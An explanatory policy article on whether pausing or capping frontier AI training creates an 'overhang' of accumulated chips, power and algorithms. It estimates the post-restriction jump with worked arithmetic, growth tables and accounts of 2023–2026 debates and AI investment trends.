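# Overhangs from restricting one input to AI training while others accumulate

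## What is an overhang, and why is it an objection to a pause?

In AI policy, an overhang is the gap between what AI developers are doing and what their accumulated resources would let them do soon after a restriction ends. The idea matters mainly because of proposals for a pause, a temporary stop to improving the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems. Suppose a government bans very large training runs for three years while chip factories keep working. When the ban ends, developers may own several times as much hardware as when it began, and they could skip the intermediate sizes and go straight to a training run far larger than any before it. Critics of pauses argue that such a jump would be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced, and that a pause could therefore leave the world worse off than no pause.

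### The inputs to a training run

A developer trains a model by having chips work through an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. The inputs are whatever the developer needs for this: chips, electric power, data-center sites, algorithms, data, money and skilled people. "Compute" is the usual word for what the chips supply, and it has two meanings. It can mean capacity, or it can mean the number of operations that one training run uses. That number is a simple product:

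training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed reached in practice × length of the run

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, using about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At their combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, those chips would have finished the run in 32 days. In practice, chips fall well short of their peak, so runs take longer. The forecast puts 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, with about 150 times the combined peak speed of the GPT-4 chips.

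Chips on that scale need a great deal of electricity, buildings that can deliver it and remove the heat, and fast links to one another, because the chips in a run constantly exchange results. Training needs all of these together, which is why people often state a developer's computing capacity in gigawatts, a unit of power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives OpenAI's data-center capacity as 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and cites an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Such figures are meaningful measures of computing capacity only if chips, power and sites grow together.

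The size of a training run is limited by the binding constraint, which is the input in shortest supply relative to need. If a lab has a million chips but only enough power for 300,000 of them, buying another million chips changes nothing, while doubling the power supply doubles the run. If a rule was holding back the power and is lifted, the lab can more than triple its run before chips become the binding constraint. The size of an overhang therefore depends on how far a developer could get before the next shortage, and a stockpile of one input can badly overstate it.

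### Measuring an overhang

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, written for the AI forecasting group AI Impacts in September 2023, defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, especially by enlarging their training runs. It measures overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If a cap holds runs to 10²⁶ operations and labs could manage 10²⁸ soon after it ends, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

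Older senses of "overhang" still cause confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* when discussing how fast AI might advance once someone had built a human-level system. In AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), the term means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone writes the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses its term for a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computers far more efficiently than before. Neither definition requires a policy. Another LessWrong post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, reports that its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. It recommends avoiding the term or defining it at each use. Its best candidate for a definition, which is close to Stein-Perlman's, is that the largest training runs could quickly be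 scaled up.

AI developers have already drawn on one overhang that no rule created. As Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recounts, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games, and AI developers could use such chips to train language models. Chip factories could also switch to new designs. The pause debate concerns overhangs that a restriction creates, or at least allows to grow.

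Overhangs come in four forms. The simplest is idle stock, meaning chips that someone owns but nobody is using. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example of how a lab might divide its computing capacity. In it, 64% goes to research and development on capabilities and 7% is idle, which covers spares, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Adding every idle chip to that research would increase its computing capacity by about a ninth, which is a small jump. Idle stock becomes important only if a restriction leaves a lot of hardware unused, for instance because new chips have no powered building to go into.

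A developer can also move chips from inference, which means running a trained model to serve users, to training, since much of the same hardware can do either job. Larsen and Dean also show the example lab after a slowdown policy has cut capabilities research to 19% of its compute and raised the share used to serve customers to 51%. If the policy ended and the lab returned to its old research share of 64%, its research compute would grow 3.4 times, or about half an order of magnitude, without any new chips. Service to customers would get worse and revenue would fall, so a lab might not return fully to 64%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* draws a related distinction between the size of a lab's compute stock and the size of its training runs, and allows that training compute may keep growing fivefold a year even if the stock grows more slowly.

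A third source of overhang is better hardware for the same money. If the price of computation halves in two and a half years, a lab that waits that long can use twice as much computation in a training run on the same budget. The peak speed of a single chip rose about eightfold between the generation that trained GPT-4 and the one at Abilene, but newer chips cost more, so the gain per dollar was smaller. A lab that hasn't been buying chips while it waited must also acquire and install them, so the jump takes as long as the deliveries do.

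The last form is algorithmic overhang, while the other three are kinds of compute overhang. It consists of known but unused methods that would make a given amount of compute go further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of training compute by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run would be about twelve times as effective after two years as one of the same size at the start. Much of this progress may not be overhang, because under a cap on the size of runs, developers would put most new methods into the runs they were still allowed to make, and capabilities would rise gradually during the restriction instead of jumping after it. Only methods that go unused add to the overhang. Methods would go unused under a complete stop to frontier training if small-scale research continued. Under a cap, methods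 that help only in larger runs could also go unused, and Stein-Perlman thinks some improvements are of this kind.

### Limits on use and limits on production

How much accumulates depends heavily on what the rule forbids. A use limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, restricts what people may do with existing inputs, while a production limit stops people from making, building or buying an input. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in spring 2026 would set a production limit by imposing a moratorium on building data centers.

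Under a cap on training runs, developers can keep buying chips and filling data centers with them, since the chips can earn money from inference. The cap can be lifted in a day, but after a ban on data centers is lifted, developers still need time to build them. However, a production limit like this ban lets labs train on the data centers they already have, so it slows progress without halting it. Other inputs may also accumulate during the ban, such as chips with no data center to house them.

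In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that his view of a pause depends largely on whether it also covers hardware and algorithms. If everyone shared his view of the risks, he wrote, the world would stop three things together: work on making general AI more capable, production of the hardware most useful for large runs, and algorithmic research that could contribute significantly to more capable general AI. He was much less sure about a "partial pause", such as a temporary ban on large runs alone. He thought that ending such a pause might lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race.

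Still, he thought a US law against training runs larger than the current state of the art would probably be good, even without limits on hardware, provided that it had broad public support and was implicitly meant to last until there was a convincing way of bounding the risks. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next administration was likely to overturn it. He held both views with low confidence. Neither pause would restrain hardware or algorithms, so they differ largely in how firmly they would hold and how they would end.

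### The objection in five premises

Spelled out, the case against a pause runs like this:

1. A restriction holds back one input to frontier training, or the use of it.
2. The other inputs keep growing in the meantime.
3. The restriction ends suddenly.
4. Developers quickly put to use what has accumulated.
5. The resulting jump is more dangerous than steady progress to the same level would have been.

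The objection needs all five premises, and each could be false. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a one in three chance of holding.

First, the restriction may not hold anything back. If it limits an input that was plentiful anyway, training runs stay the size they would have been. If labs can evade it, say by moving abroad, progress continues elsewhere. That may be a good reason to dislike the policy, but it is separate from the overhang objection, because frontier developers would still be using their inputs as they arrive instead of accumulating them.

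The other inputs might not keep growing during a pause. Companies buy chips and build data centers because they expect to profit from better AI, and a long pause could undermine that expectation. But demand for today's models might be enough to sustain the investment. Second Thoughts reports that installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in early 2026 and that demand was growing even faster.

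Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap could end suddenly. The government could let it expire, or someone could meet a condition set for ending it. A legislature might repeal it after a "Sputnik moment", a fright about a foreign rival's progress, or a court might find it illegal. He thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. A cap that rises in steps would release the accumulated compute gradually, and a cap that stays in force and that nobody can evade would never release it. He advises people who design caps to think beforehand about when theirs will end and what comes next.

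It is less clear whether developers could use the stock quickly. Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models. In the catch-up model, a lab catches up after a pause to where it would have been without one. In the resume model, progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause permanently delays progress by two years. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two and does not claim to know where, but he gives reasons for thinking that full catch-up is unrealistic. Labs learn from each run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a lab that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better systems also help AI progress by bringing in revenue and investment, attracting researchers, generating useful data and speeding up research. A paused industry would lose some of these benefits. He doubted that any close historical analogue exists, though others have looked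 for one, as in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*.

The premise about danger assumes that people cope better with change in small steps. OpenAI's February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes the general case that a gradual transition gives institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. But a pause also gives them time, before the jump. Stein-Perlman compares two years of progress spread over two years with two years of nothing followed by the same progress all at once. He leans towards the smooth path because he thinks time is most useful for safety work near the end, when researchers have stronger models to study. Someone who thinks the paused years would go to urgent preparation could lean towards the pause.

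### From the 2023 letter to the pacing debate

The argument predates the first prominent proposal for a pause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* held that reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, or systems generally smarter than humans) sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff afterwards, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

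The next month Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was almost purely a use limit, since it left chip production and most algorithmic research unrestricted. Critics argued that, because of this, a longer ban would lead to a larger jump in capabilities when it ended, and that something like a major war could end it suddenly. They added that fear of the jump would give people a reason to extend the ban, and that every extension would make the eventual jump larger.

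By September, Stein-Perlman was calling the blanket version of the argument "far too strong". He pointed out that it clearly did not apply to policies that slow the spread of ideas or make compute more expensive, and that the overhang might not be a problem even under a cap on training compute.

In spring 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that the world had little or no compute overhang, because new techniques had kept arriving at the limit of what existing hardware could support. He thought this was lucky and worth protecting, since progress has to wait for infrastructure and governments can keep track of the few companies able to build it. A pause, he argued, would put that at risk. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answered that overhangs matter little compared with the acceleration to expect once AI systems take over AI research from people. In a reply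 there, Leicht said he expected a pause to hurt AI developers badly and send some of their compute to other uses, while determined actors looked for different routes to advanced AI. The standard objection assumes that compute keeps accumulating during a pause, so it is hard to square with that reply.

The 2023 form of the objection came back that summer, against the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would have the United States and China halt software progress while building up massive amounts of compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this compute would dramatically speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. By September, several heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported. They called it pacing, meaning deliberately slowing frontier development above some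 level of capability without necessarily stopping it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter that gave the idea its name, described the intended slowdown as temporary in remarks that appear in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Because the slowdown would end, the question of an overhang applies to it too. It applies with some force to the cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November, because the chips taken away from capabilities research would stay switched on, serving customers and running safety experiments.

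## How large a jump could follow when a restriction ends?

The size of the overhang from chips that stay on during a slowdown is partly a matter of arithmetic, most of which follows two rules. Developers need both chips and power, so the scarcer of the two limits how much they can compute. Better algorithms then multiply the effect of that compute.

### Chips and power

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the rated power of NVIDIA's B300, a top AI chip of 2025, at 1,100 watts. Servers, networking and cooling need electricity too, and Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for them. Each B300 therefore needs about 2.75 kilowatts, and a gigawatt can run about 360,000 of them. Whichever of the two is the binding constraint sets the usable compute:

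usable compute = the smaller of (computing power of installed chips) and (available power × performance per watt)

The ratio of chips to power can vary somewhat, because an operator can run chips below their rated power or replace old chips with new ones that compute more per watt. But after allowing for better chips, the two inputs seem to grow together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's power capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity therefore grew nine or ten times in two years, while OpenAI's computing power grew about 17 times. This means computing power per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, which is roughly how fast AI hardware has been getting more efficient.

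### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer starts with just enough power to run all its chips, and call its usable compute 1. A rule then freezes its stock of chips for three years, while its power supply doubles every year. At the end, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the power, enough to run eight times as many chips, but its usable compute is still 1 because it has no more chips than before.

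Chips may also have improved in the meantime. If performance per watt rises 1.4 times a year, the newest designs compute 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 times as much per watt as the old ones. Eight times the power could then run 8 × 2.7 ≈ 22 times the original compute. (This assumes that the developer replaces its old chips too. If it keeps them, the figure is about 20.)

The doubling of power is the least certain assumption. Companies may build fewer power supplies if no customers can install new chips. If the freeze slowed power growth to 30% a year, power would reach 2.2 times its starting level after three years, and the possible jump would be 2.2 × 2.7 ≈ 6. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on whether the other inputs keep accumulating.

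| Compute, relative to the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| Chips frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible if the freeze ends then, power doubling yearly | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| Possible if the freeze ends then, power growing 1.3 times a year | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6 |

The first and third rows are identical. Without the freeze, the developer would have bought chips to match its power and reached 22 anyway. The jump from the frozen level is large, but it only returns the developer to the path it would have been on. In the last row, the developer doesn't get that far. If growth then resumes at 2.8 times a year, it needs about fifteen months to reach 22, so the three-year freeze causes a lasting delay of fifteen months. The catch-up and resume models that Stein-Perlman described for AI Impacts are the two extremes of this calculation.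 The developer catches up fully if everything else accumulates at its old rate, and resumes from where it stopped if nothing else accumulates.

The size of the jump depends as much on how long the restriction lasts as on the growth rates. With growth of 2.8 times a year, a six-month freeze allows a jump of only 1.7 times.

In this model, a restriction can't raise compute above what it would have been otherwise unless it makes some input grow faster. Usable compute is the smallest of several quantities, so if none of them is larger than it would have been, the smallest can't be either. An input might grow faster if, for example, a developer barred from spending money on training saved it for three years and then spent it all at once.

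Scarce power could have a similar effect on chip design. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that performance per watt now matters more than performance relative to the total cost of owning the hardware, because electricity for new data centers is so hard to secure. A legal limit on power would strengthen the incentive to design efficient chips. If designers responded by making chips more efficient than they otherwise would have, then once the limit ended, compute could exceed the level it would have reached without the limit.

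In this example, a freeze on power also holds back compute less than a freeze on chips does, because the developer can keep replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Its compute still grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and reaches 2.7 times its starting level after three years. If the missing power then arrives all at once, compute jumps by a factor of 8 instead of 22, because the developer has already used the efficiency gains.

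### Algorithms

A better training method doesn't need a matching supply of anything else. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* expresses this as a product:

effective compute = algorithmic multiplier × training compute

A method that doubles the multiplier raises effective compute as much as doubling training compute would, whichever physical input is scarce, and it does so as soon as developers use it. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as the paper estimates, they would improve 43-fold in three years. In the chip-freeze example, effective compute would then rise 43-fold during the freeze, and only the 22-fold gain from hardware would come as a jump at the end.

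If a stop to all frontier training left three years of new methods unused, both gains would arrive together, and effective compute could jump about 940-fold. This is an upper bound, because in the same paper's model the main input to algorithmic progress is compute for experiments, so a freeze on chips would slow that progress too.

Gains from algorithms and compute also multiply only roughly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold cut in the compute needed, but the measured cut was 7.9-fold. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance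 both had to reach. They extrapolate that two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured logarithmically.

While a freeze holds compute at one level, algorithms would probably improve more slowly than historical averages suggest, because part of the measured progress came from running the same methods at ever larger scale. But when compute jumps, methods whose benefits grow with scale become more valuable, so effective compute could jump by more than the hardware does.

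### Current growth rates

The table below replaces the illustrative rates with recent estimates. The figures for training compute, chip sales and performance per dollar come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The rates for single sites are calculated from Epoch AI's doubling times of seven months for computing capacity and ten months for power. Epoch AI also estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. The range for algorithms runs from the 3.5 above to the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

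| | Growth per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in frontier training runs | 5× | 125× |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3× | 35× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 16× |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3× | 12× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 3.3× |
| Performance per watt | 1.4× | 2.7× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5× to 6× | 43× to 216× |

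With these numbers, a three-year freeze on chips at the largest site would allow a jump of about 33 times (12 × 2.7) if power kept to its trend. For the world as a whole, 16 times is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity recently grew at a similar rate, 2.6 times in a year. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and three years at that pace would multiply it by 64. But a single company or site can only grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and that can't go on for long. The illustrative 22 times is therefore a reasonable middle figure for a three-year freeze in which nothing else slows down.

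Some of these rates are less steady than they look. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and growth then fell to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that it has slowed further, though they aren't statistically significant. Performance per dollar improves in spurts. By Epoch AI's estimate, it rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. So a short freeze could leave a large backlog of better hardware or almost none, depending on whether a new generation of chips arrived during the freeze.

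The size of the jump depends on the measure of efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit arithmetic per watt improved 55% a year in the best NVIDIA chips, which would make the illustrative jump about 30 instead of 22. But memory bandwidth, which limits how quickly data reaches the processor, rose only 19% a year per watt. For work that depends mainly on memory, the jump would be about 14.

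The estimates of algorithmic improvement are the least certain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites 2- to 6-fold.

Under a use limit, the 125 in the first row may overstate the overhang after three years, because it extends a trend that might well have ended without any cap. Training runs have been growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips, partly because developers ran them for longer. Developers can also give the largest runs a bigger share of their hardware, but that share can only grow so far. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes in one of its calculations that training takes a tenth of a lab's research compute. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 80% after three years, with almost no room left to grow. In 2025 Epoch AI thought labs might sustain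 fivefold annual growth for another one or two years by shifting compute to training.

### How quickly the jump could come

When a use limit ends, the hardware is already running. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data center, and Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 30% of this, as Epoch AI assumes in a rough calculation, the site could complete a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. If a law had been holding runs to 10²⁶ operations, the first run after its repeal could be 35 times as large as any before it, using only machines that exist today. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be enough for 10²⁸ operations in about three and a half months.

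Two things would limit the jump. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, so shutting down its products completely would only double its research compute. Most of a large jump would have to come from chips that arrived during the cap. Hardware spread over many sites is also harder to use for one run. A report listed in *AI energy use* shows how a 10-gigawatt run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site in November 2026 had just over one gigawatt.

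After a production limit, someone still has to make the missing input, and that takes much longer. Epoch AI gives these typical lead times:

| What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting existing chips | About zero |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | About 2 years |
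| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Suppose that in the chip freeze example, chip factories stood idle and restart at their old level of output. Just before the freeze took hold, suppliers were ready to double the developer's stock of chips in a year, so in the first year after release they can deliver as many chips as it already has. If output doubles every year as before, they deliver twice that number in the second year and four times in the third. It therefore takes three years to use all the available power. If the new chips are 2.7 times as good as the old ones and do not improve further, compute reaches 3.7 times its frozen level after one year, 9 times after two and 20 times after three. Ordinary growth from that level would have given 2.8, 7.8 and 22 times. So a developer with eight times the power but no stockpile of new chips gets hardly any jump and more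 or less resumes from where it stopped, even though its overhang is 22-fold on paper.

The result changes if chips exist elsewhere. A rule might freeze purchases in only one country, or by one company, while factories keep supplying everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than all of Colossus 2. If sellers could redirect even part of those shipments, the wait would be months instead of years. A freeze on data centers could also leave chips in storage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, so a stockpile would keep some of its value, although its oldest chips would be much less efficient than new ones by the time the freeze ended.

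After a data-center ban ends, the wait for new computing capacity depends on how much preparation the ban allowed. Gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years to build, but xAI completed the first Colossus data center, which had over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies can also start on permits before they have the funding. Capacity would therefore jump much more abruptly after a ban that let owners obtain permits and connect power lines than after one that stopped all work on a site.

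Once the missing input arrives, the next scarce input limits the jump, and that could well be money. Even with hardware 3.3 times cheaper per unit of computing, a 22-fold increase in compute costs almost seven times as much. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so at that ratio it would need around $330 billion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an August 2026 case study of Anthropic which suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute, but this concerns growth at its usual pace. The same page reports that the capital spending of five large technology companies is on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, which leaves less room for a sudden sevenfold rise. Epoch AI has also argued that investors prefer to scale up in steps and check the returns each time. If investors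 would pay for only a fivefold increase in compute, the jump would be fivefold even if there were enough power for a larger one.

### From compute to capability

A model trained with 22 times the compute isn't 22 times as capable, in any sense that people have managed to measure. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. On that scale, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

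capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + a term for the quality of the algorithms

A 22-fold jump adds 0.168 × ln 22 ≈ 0.52 units. The most capable models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year from compute and algorithms together, so the jump equals about eleven months of normal progress. It is also close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* offers a second way to convert compute into capability. It measures capability by the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's data, the time horizon rises in proportion to training compute raised to the power of about 0.454.

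| Jump in training compute | Gain on the capability scale | Equivalent in normal progress | Tasks become longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 0.30 | 7 months | 2.3× |
| 22× | 0.52 | 11 months | 4× |
| 125× | 0.81 | 18 months | 9× |

These conversions are rough. The 0.168 figure averages three families of Meta's Llama models, whose individual values range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the eleven months could be anything from about eight to thirteen. Using the faster pace of progress that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024 makes it about nine. For a 22-fold jump, their own conversion into task length gives an increase of nearly 7 times, instead of 4. The exponent of 0.454 comes from only two model families, and returns seem to level off somewhat among the largest models, so the bottom row may be too high.

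Even so, because of the logarithm, the jump would be much smaller than the headline numbers suggest. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, or 0.9 over a three-year freeze. If that rate held, developers would make almost two-thirds of the three years' progress gradually during the freeze, and the rest would come as a jump when it ended. If the freeze also slowed algorithmic research, there would be less gradual progress, but the jump would be no larger.

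The number of copies of a model that a developer can run rises in direct proportion to compute. A lab that suddenly has 22 times the hardware can run 22 times as many AI agents on the first day, before it has trained anything new. If those agents do useful AI research, the increase in their number could matter more than any single model's gain in capability. This sudden increase would mainly follow the end of a production limit. Under a cap on training runs, developers can use new chips to run agents as soon as the chips arrive, so the number of agents grows gradually while the cap is still in force.

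## Do the other inputs keep accumulating while one is restricted?

In the chip-freeze example, slower growth in power cut the possible jump from 22-fold to 6-fold. Growth in any unrestricted input could slow in the same way, because it depends on continued investment, which the restriction makes less profitable.

### The reply from investment

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post written in August 2023, answers the overhang objection by arguing that a pause would reduce demand for three inputs to frontier progress: hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. Infrastructure here includes everything from better tools for large training runs to having enough very able people working on one problem in one place. The author expects lower demand to mean less research into better chips, slower growth in chip production, less algorithmic research and fewer people entering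 the field. Some steps also have to happen in order, because factories must be built before they can make chips, and chips must be made before researchers can run experiments on them. Working through much of the overhang might therefore take developers almost as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause.

The author argues that a pause holding back one input would slow the others too, because the inputs share the same customers. The author concedes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if the other inputs carried on at the same speed.

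Commenters disagreed, and one estimated how much larger the first training run after a three-year pause could be. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, for a 64-fold gain, and that algorithms would improve at least as much, for a combined gain of 4,096. If budgets for the largest runs also doubled every year, the first run after the pause could be effectively about 32,000 times larger. The hardware figure is much too high. The commenter used Nvidia's gaming chips as the yardstick, but these get a new generation roughly every two years, and at the recent rate performance per dollar improves only 3.3-fold in three years. With that correction, hardware and budgets together give 3.3 × 8 ≈ 26, close to the illustrative 22. Most of the 26 comes from assuming that budgets keep doubling, which the post disputes, while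 hardware improvement contributes a factor of about three.

Other replies pointed to demand from gamers, who also buy Nvidia's graphics cards, from people wanting more inference from existing models, and from robotics, which would need hardware even if AI stopped improving. Another commenter agreed that the post's logic holds for a thorough pause on AI research, but thought that capping only the largest training runs would leave 90% of the overhang problem. They added that a cap shrinks the leaders' effective lead, which gives new companies a reason to invest in catching up before the cap ends.

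The point about games is much weaker now. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion. Nvidia's sales to gamers in 2025 were only a few billion dollars a quarter. The point about inference has held up much better, since OpenAI already uses about half its compute to serve users.

The two sides also disagree about what the 2023 chip shortage shows. The post's author took it as strong evidence against a jump, reasoning that if manufacturers expanded cautiously during a boom, they would be even more cautious after their largest customers cut orders. A commenter replied that physical limits constrain how fast anyone can build, and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, profited from keeping supply short. Whichever explanation is right, a shortage probably makes accumulation more likely at first, because losing some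 buyers would shorten the queue for chips before it idled any factory.

### How far spending would have to fall

Suppose the world's computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that 60% of it arrived in the past year. A restriction then changes how much buyers spend on chips, while performance per dollar keeps improving at 1.49 times a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, capacity after three years would be:

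| Spending on chips during the restriction | Capacity after three years |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing at its recent pace | 16× |
| Stays at last year's level | 5× |
| Halves at once and stays there | 3× |
| Stops | 1× |

If spending stops growing, the overhang is less than a third of what it would have been, so the investment reply matters a lot to the size of the jump. But even if buyers halve their spending, capacity triples. The overhang would disappear only if they stopped buying almost completely, or bought only enough to replace chips that wear out. Progress in chip design might also slow, as the post predicts, but even with no improvement in performance per dollar, capacity would still nearly double if buyers halved their spending.

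The investment reply is therefore a better reason to lower a simple extrapolation's estimate of the overhang than to expect no overhang.

### What investors did in late 2026

The second half of 2026 offers some evidence of how spending responds when expected revenue weakens. MacCarthy and Klaus's *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026) recounts that on October 14 the research firm Gartner estimated the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that on November 5 the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4% and Nvidia fell 9.3%. Two weeks later the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 10% in its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026).

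Falling share prices alone don't stop construction, but borrowing had already become harder. Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. Forecasts of construction then fell too. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of 2027–2030 spending by "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. It cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.cn (中财网) in *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026).

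The gap between those cuts suggests that the response to a pause would depend on who was paying. Neoclouds borrow heavily, and lenders can withdraw within months. Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses, although Croucher notes that most of the large American cloud companies now have negative free cash flow. The industry would therefore enter a pause more dependent on lenders' confidence than it was in 2023, which strengthens the investment reply. Even so, the reduced forecast has neocloud spending growing by about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028, so accumulation would be slower but still faster than in the flat-spending row of the table.

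Chip rents fell as well. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour per chip to $10–12, and that Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, in most cases the first monthly fall on record, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which attributed the fall to new supply. That supply included about 300 megawatts of capacity that needed new tenants after US export rules changed. Rents had also risen steeply beforehand, so the fall is weak evidence that demand had dropped.

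As a test of how investors would react to a legal pause, the episode has a more basic problem, which is that several things happened at once. NPR lists higher interest rates, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive resigned. AP adds the fear that governments could force pauses in data-center construction. MacCarthy and Klaus think doubts about revenue mattered more than regulation, because AI shares were falling before the election. The fate of CoreWeave, a neocloud, gives their view a little support. A construction ban would make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, yet CoreWeave fell 9.8% on November 5 along with the chipmakers. (That is far from conclusive, since much of its value depends on plans to expand.)

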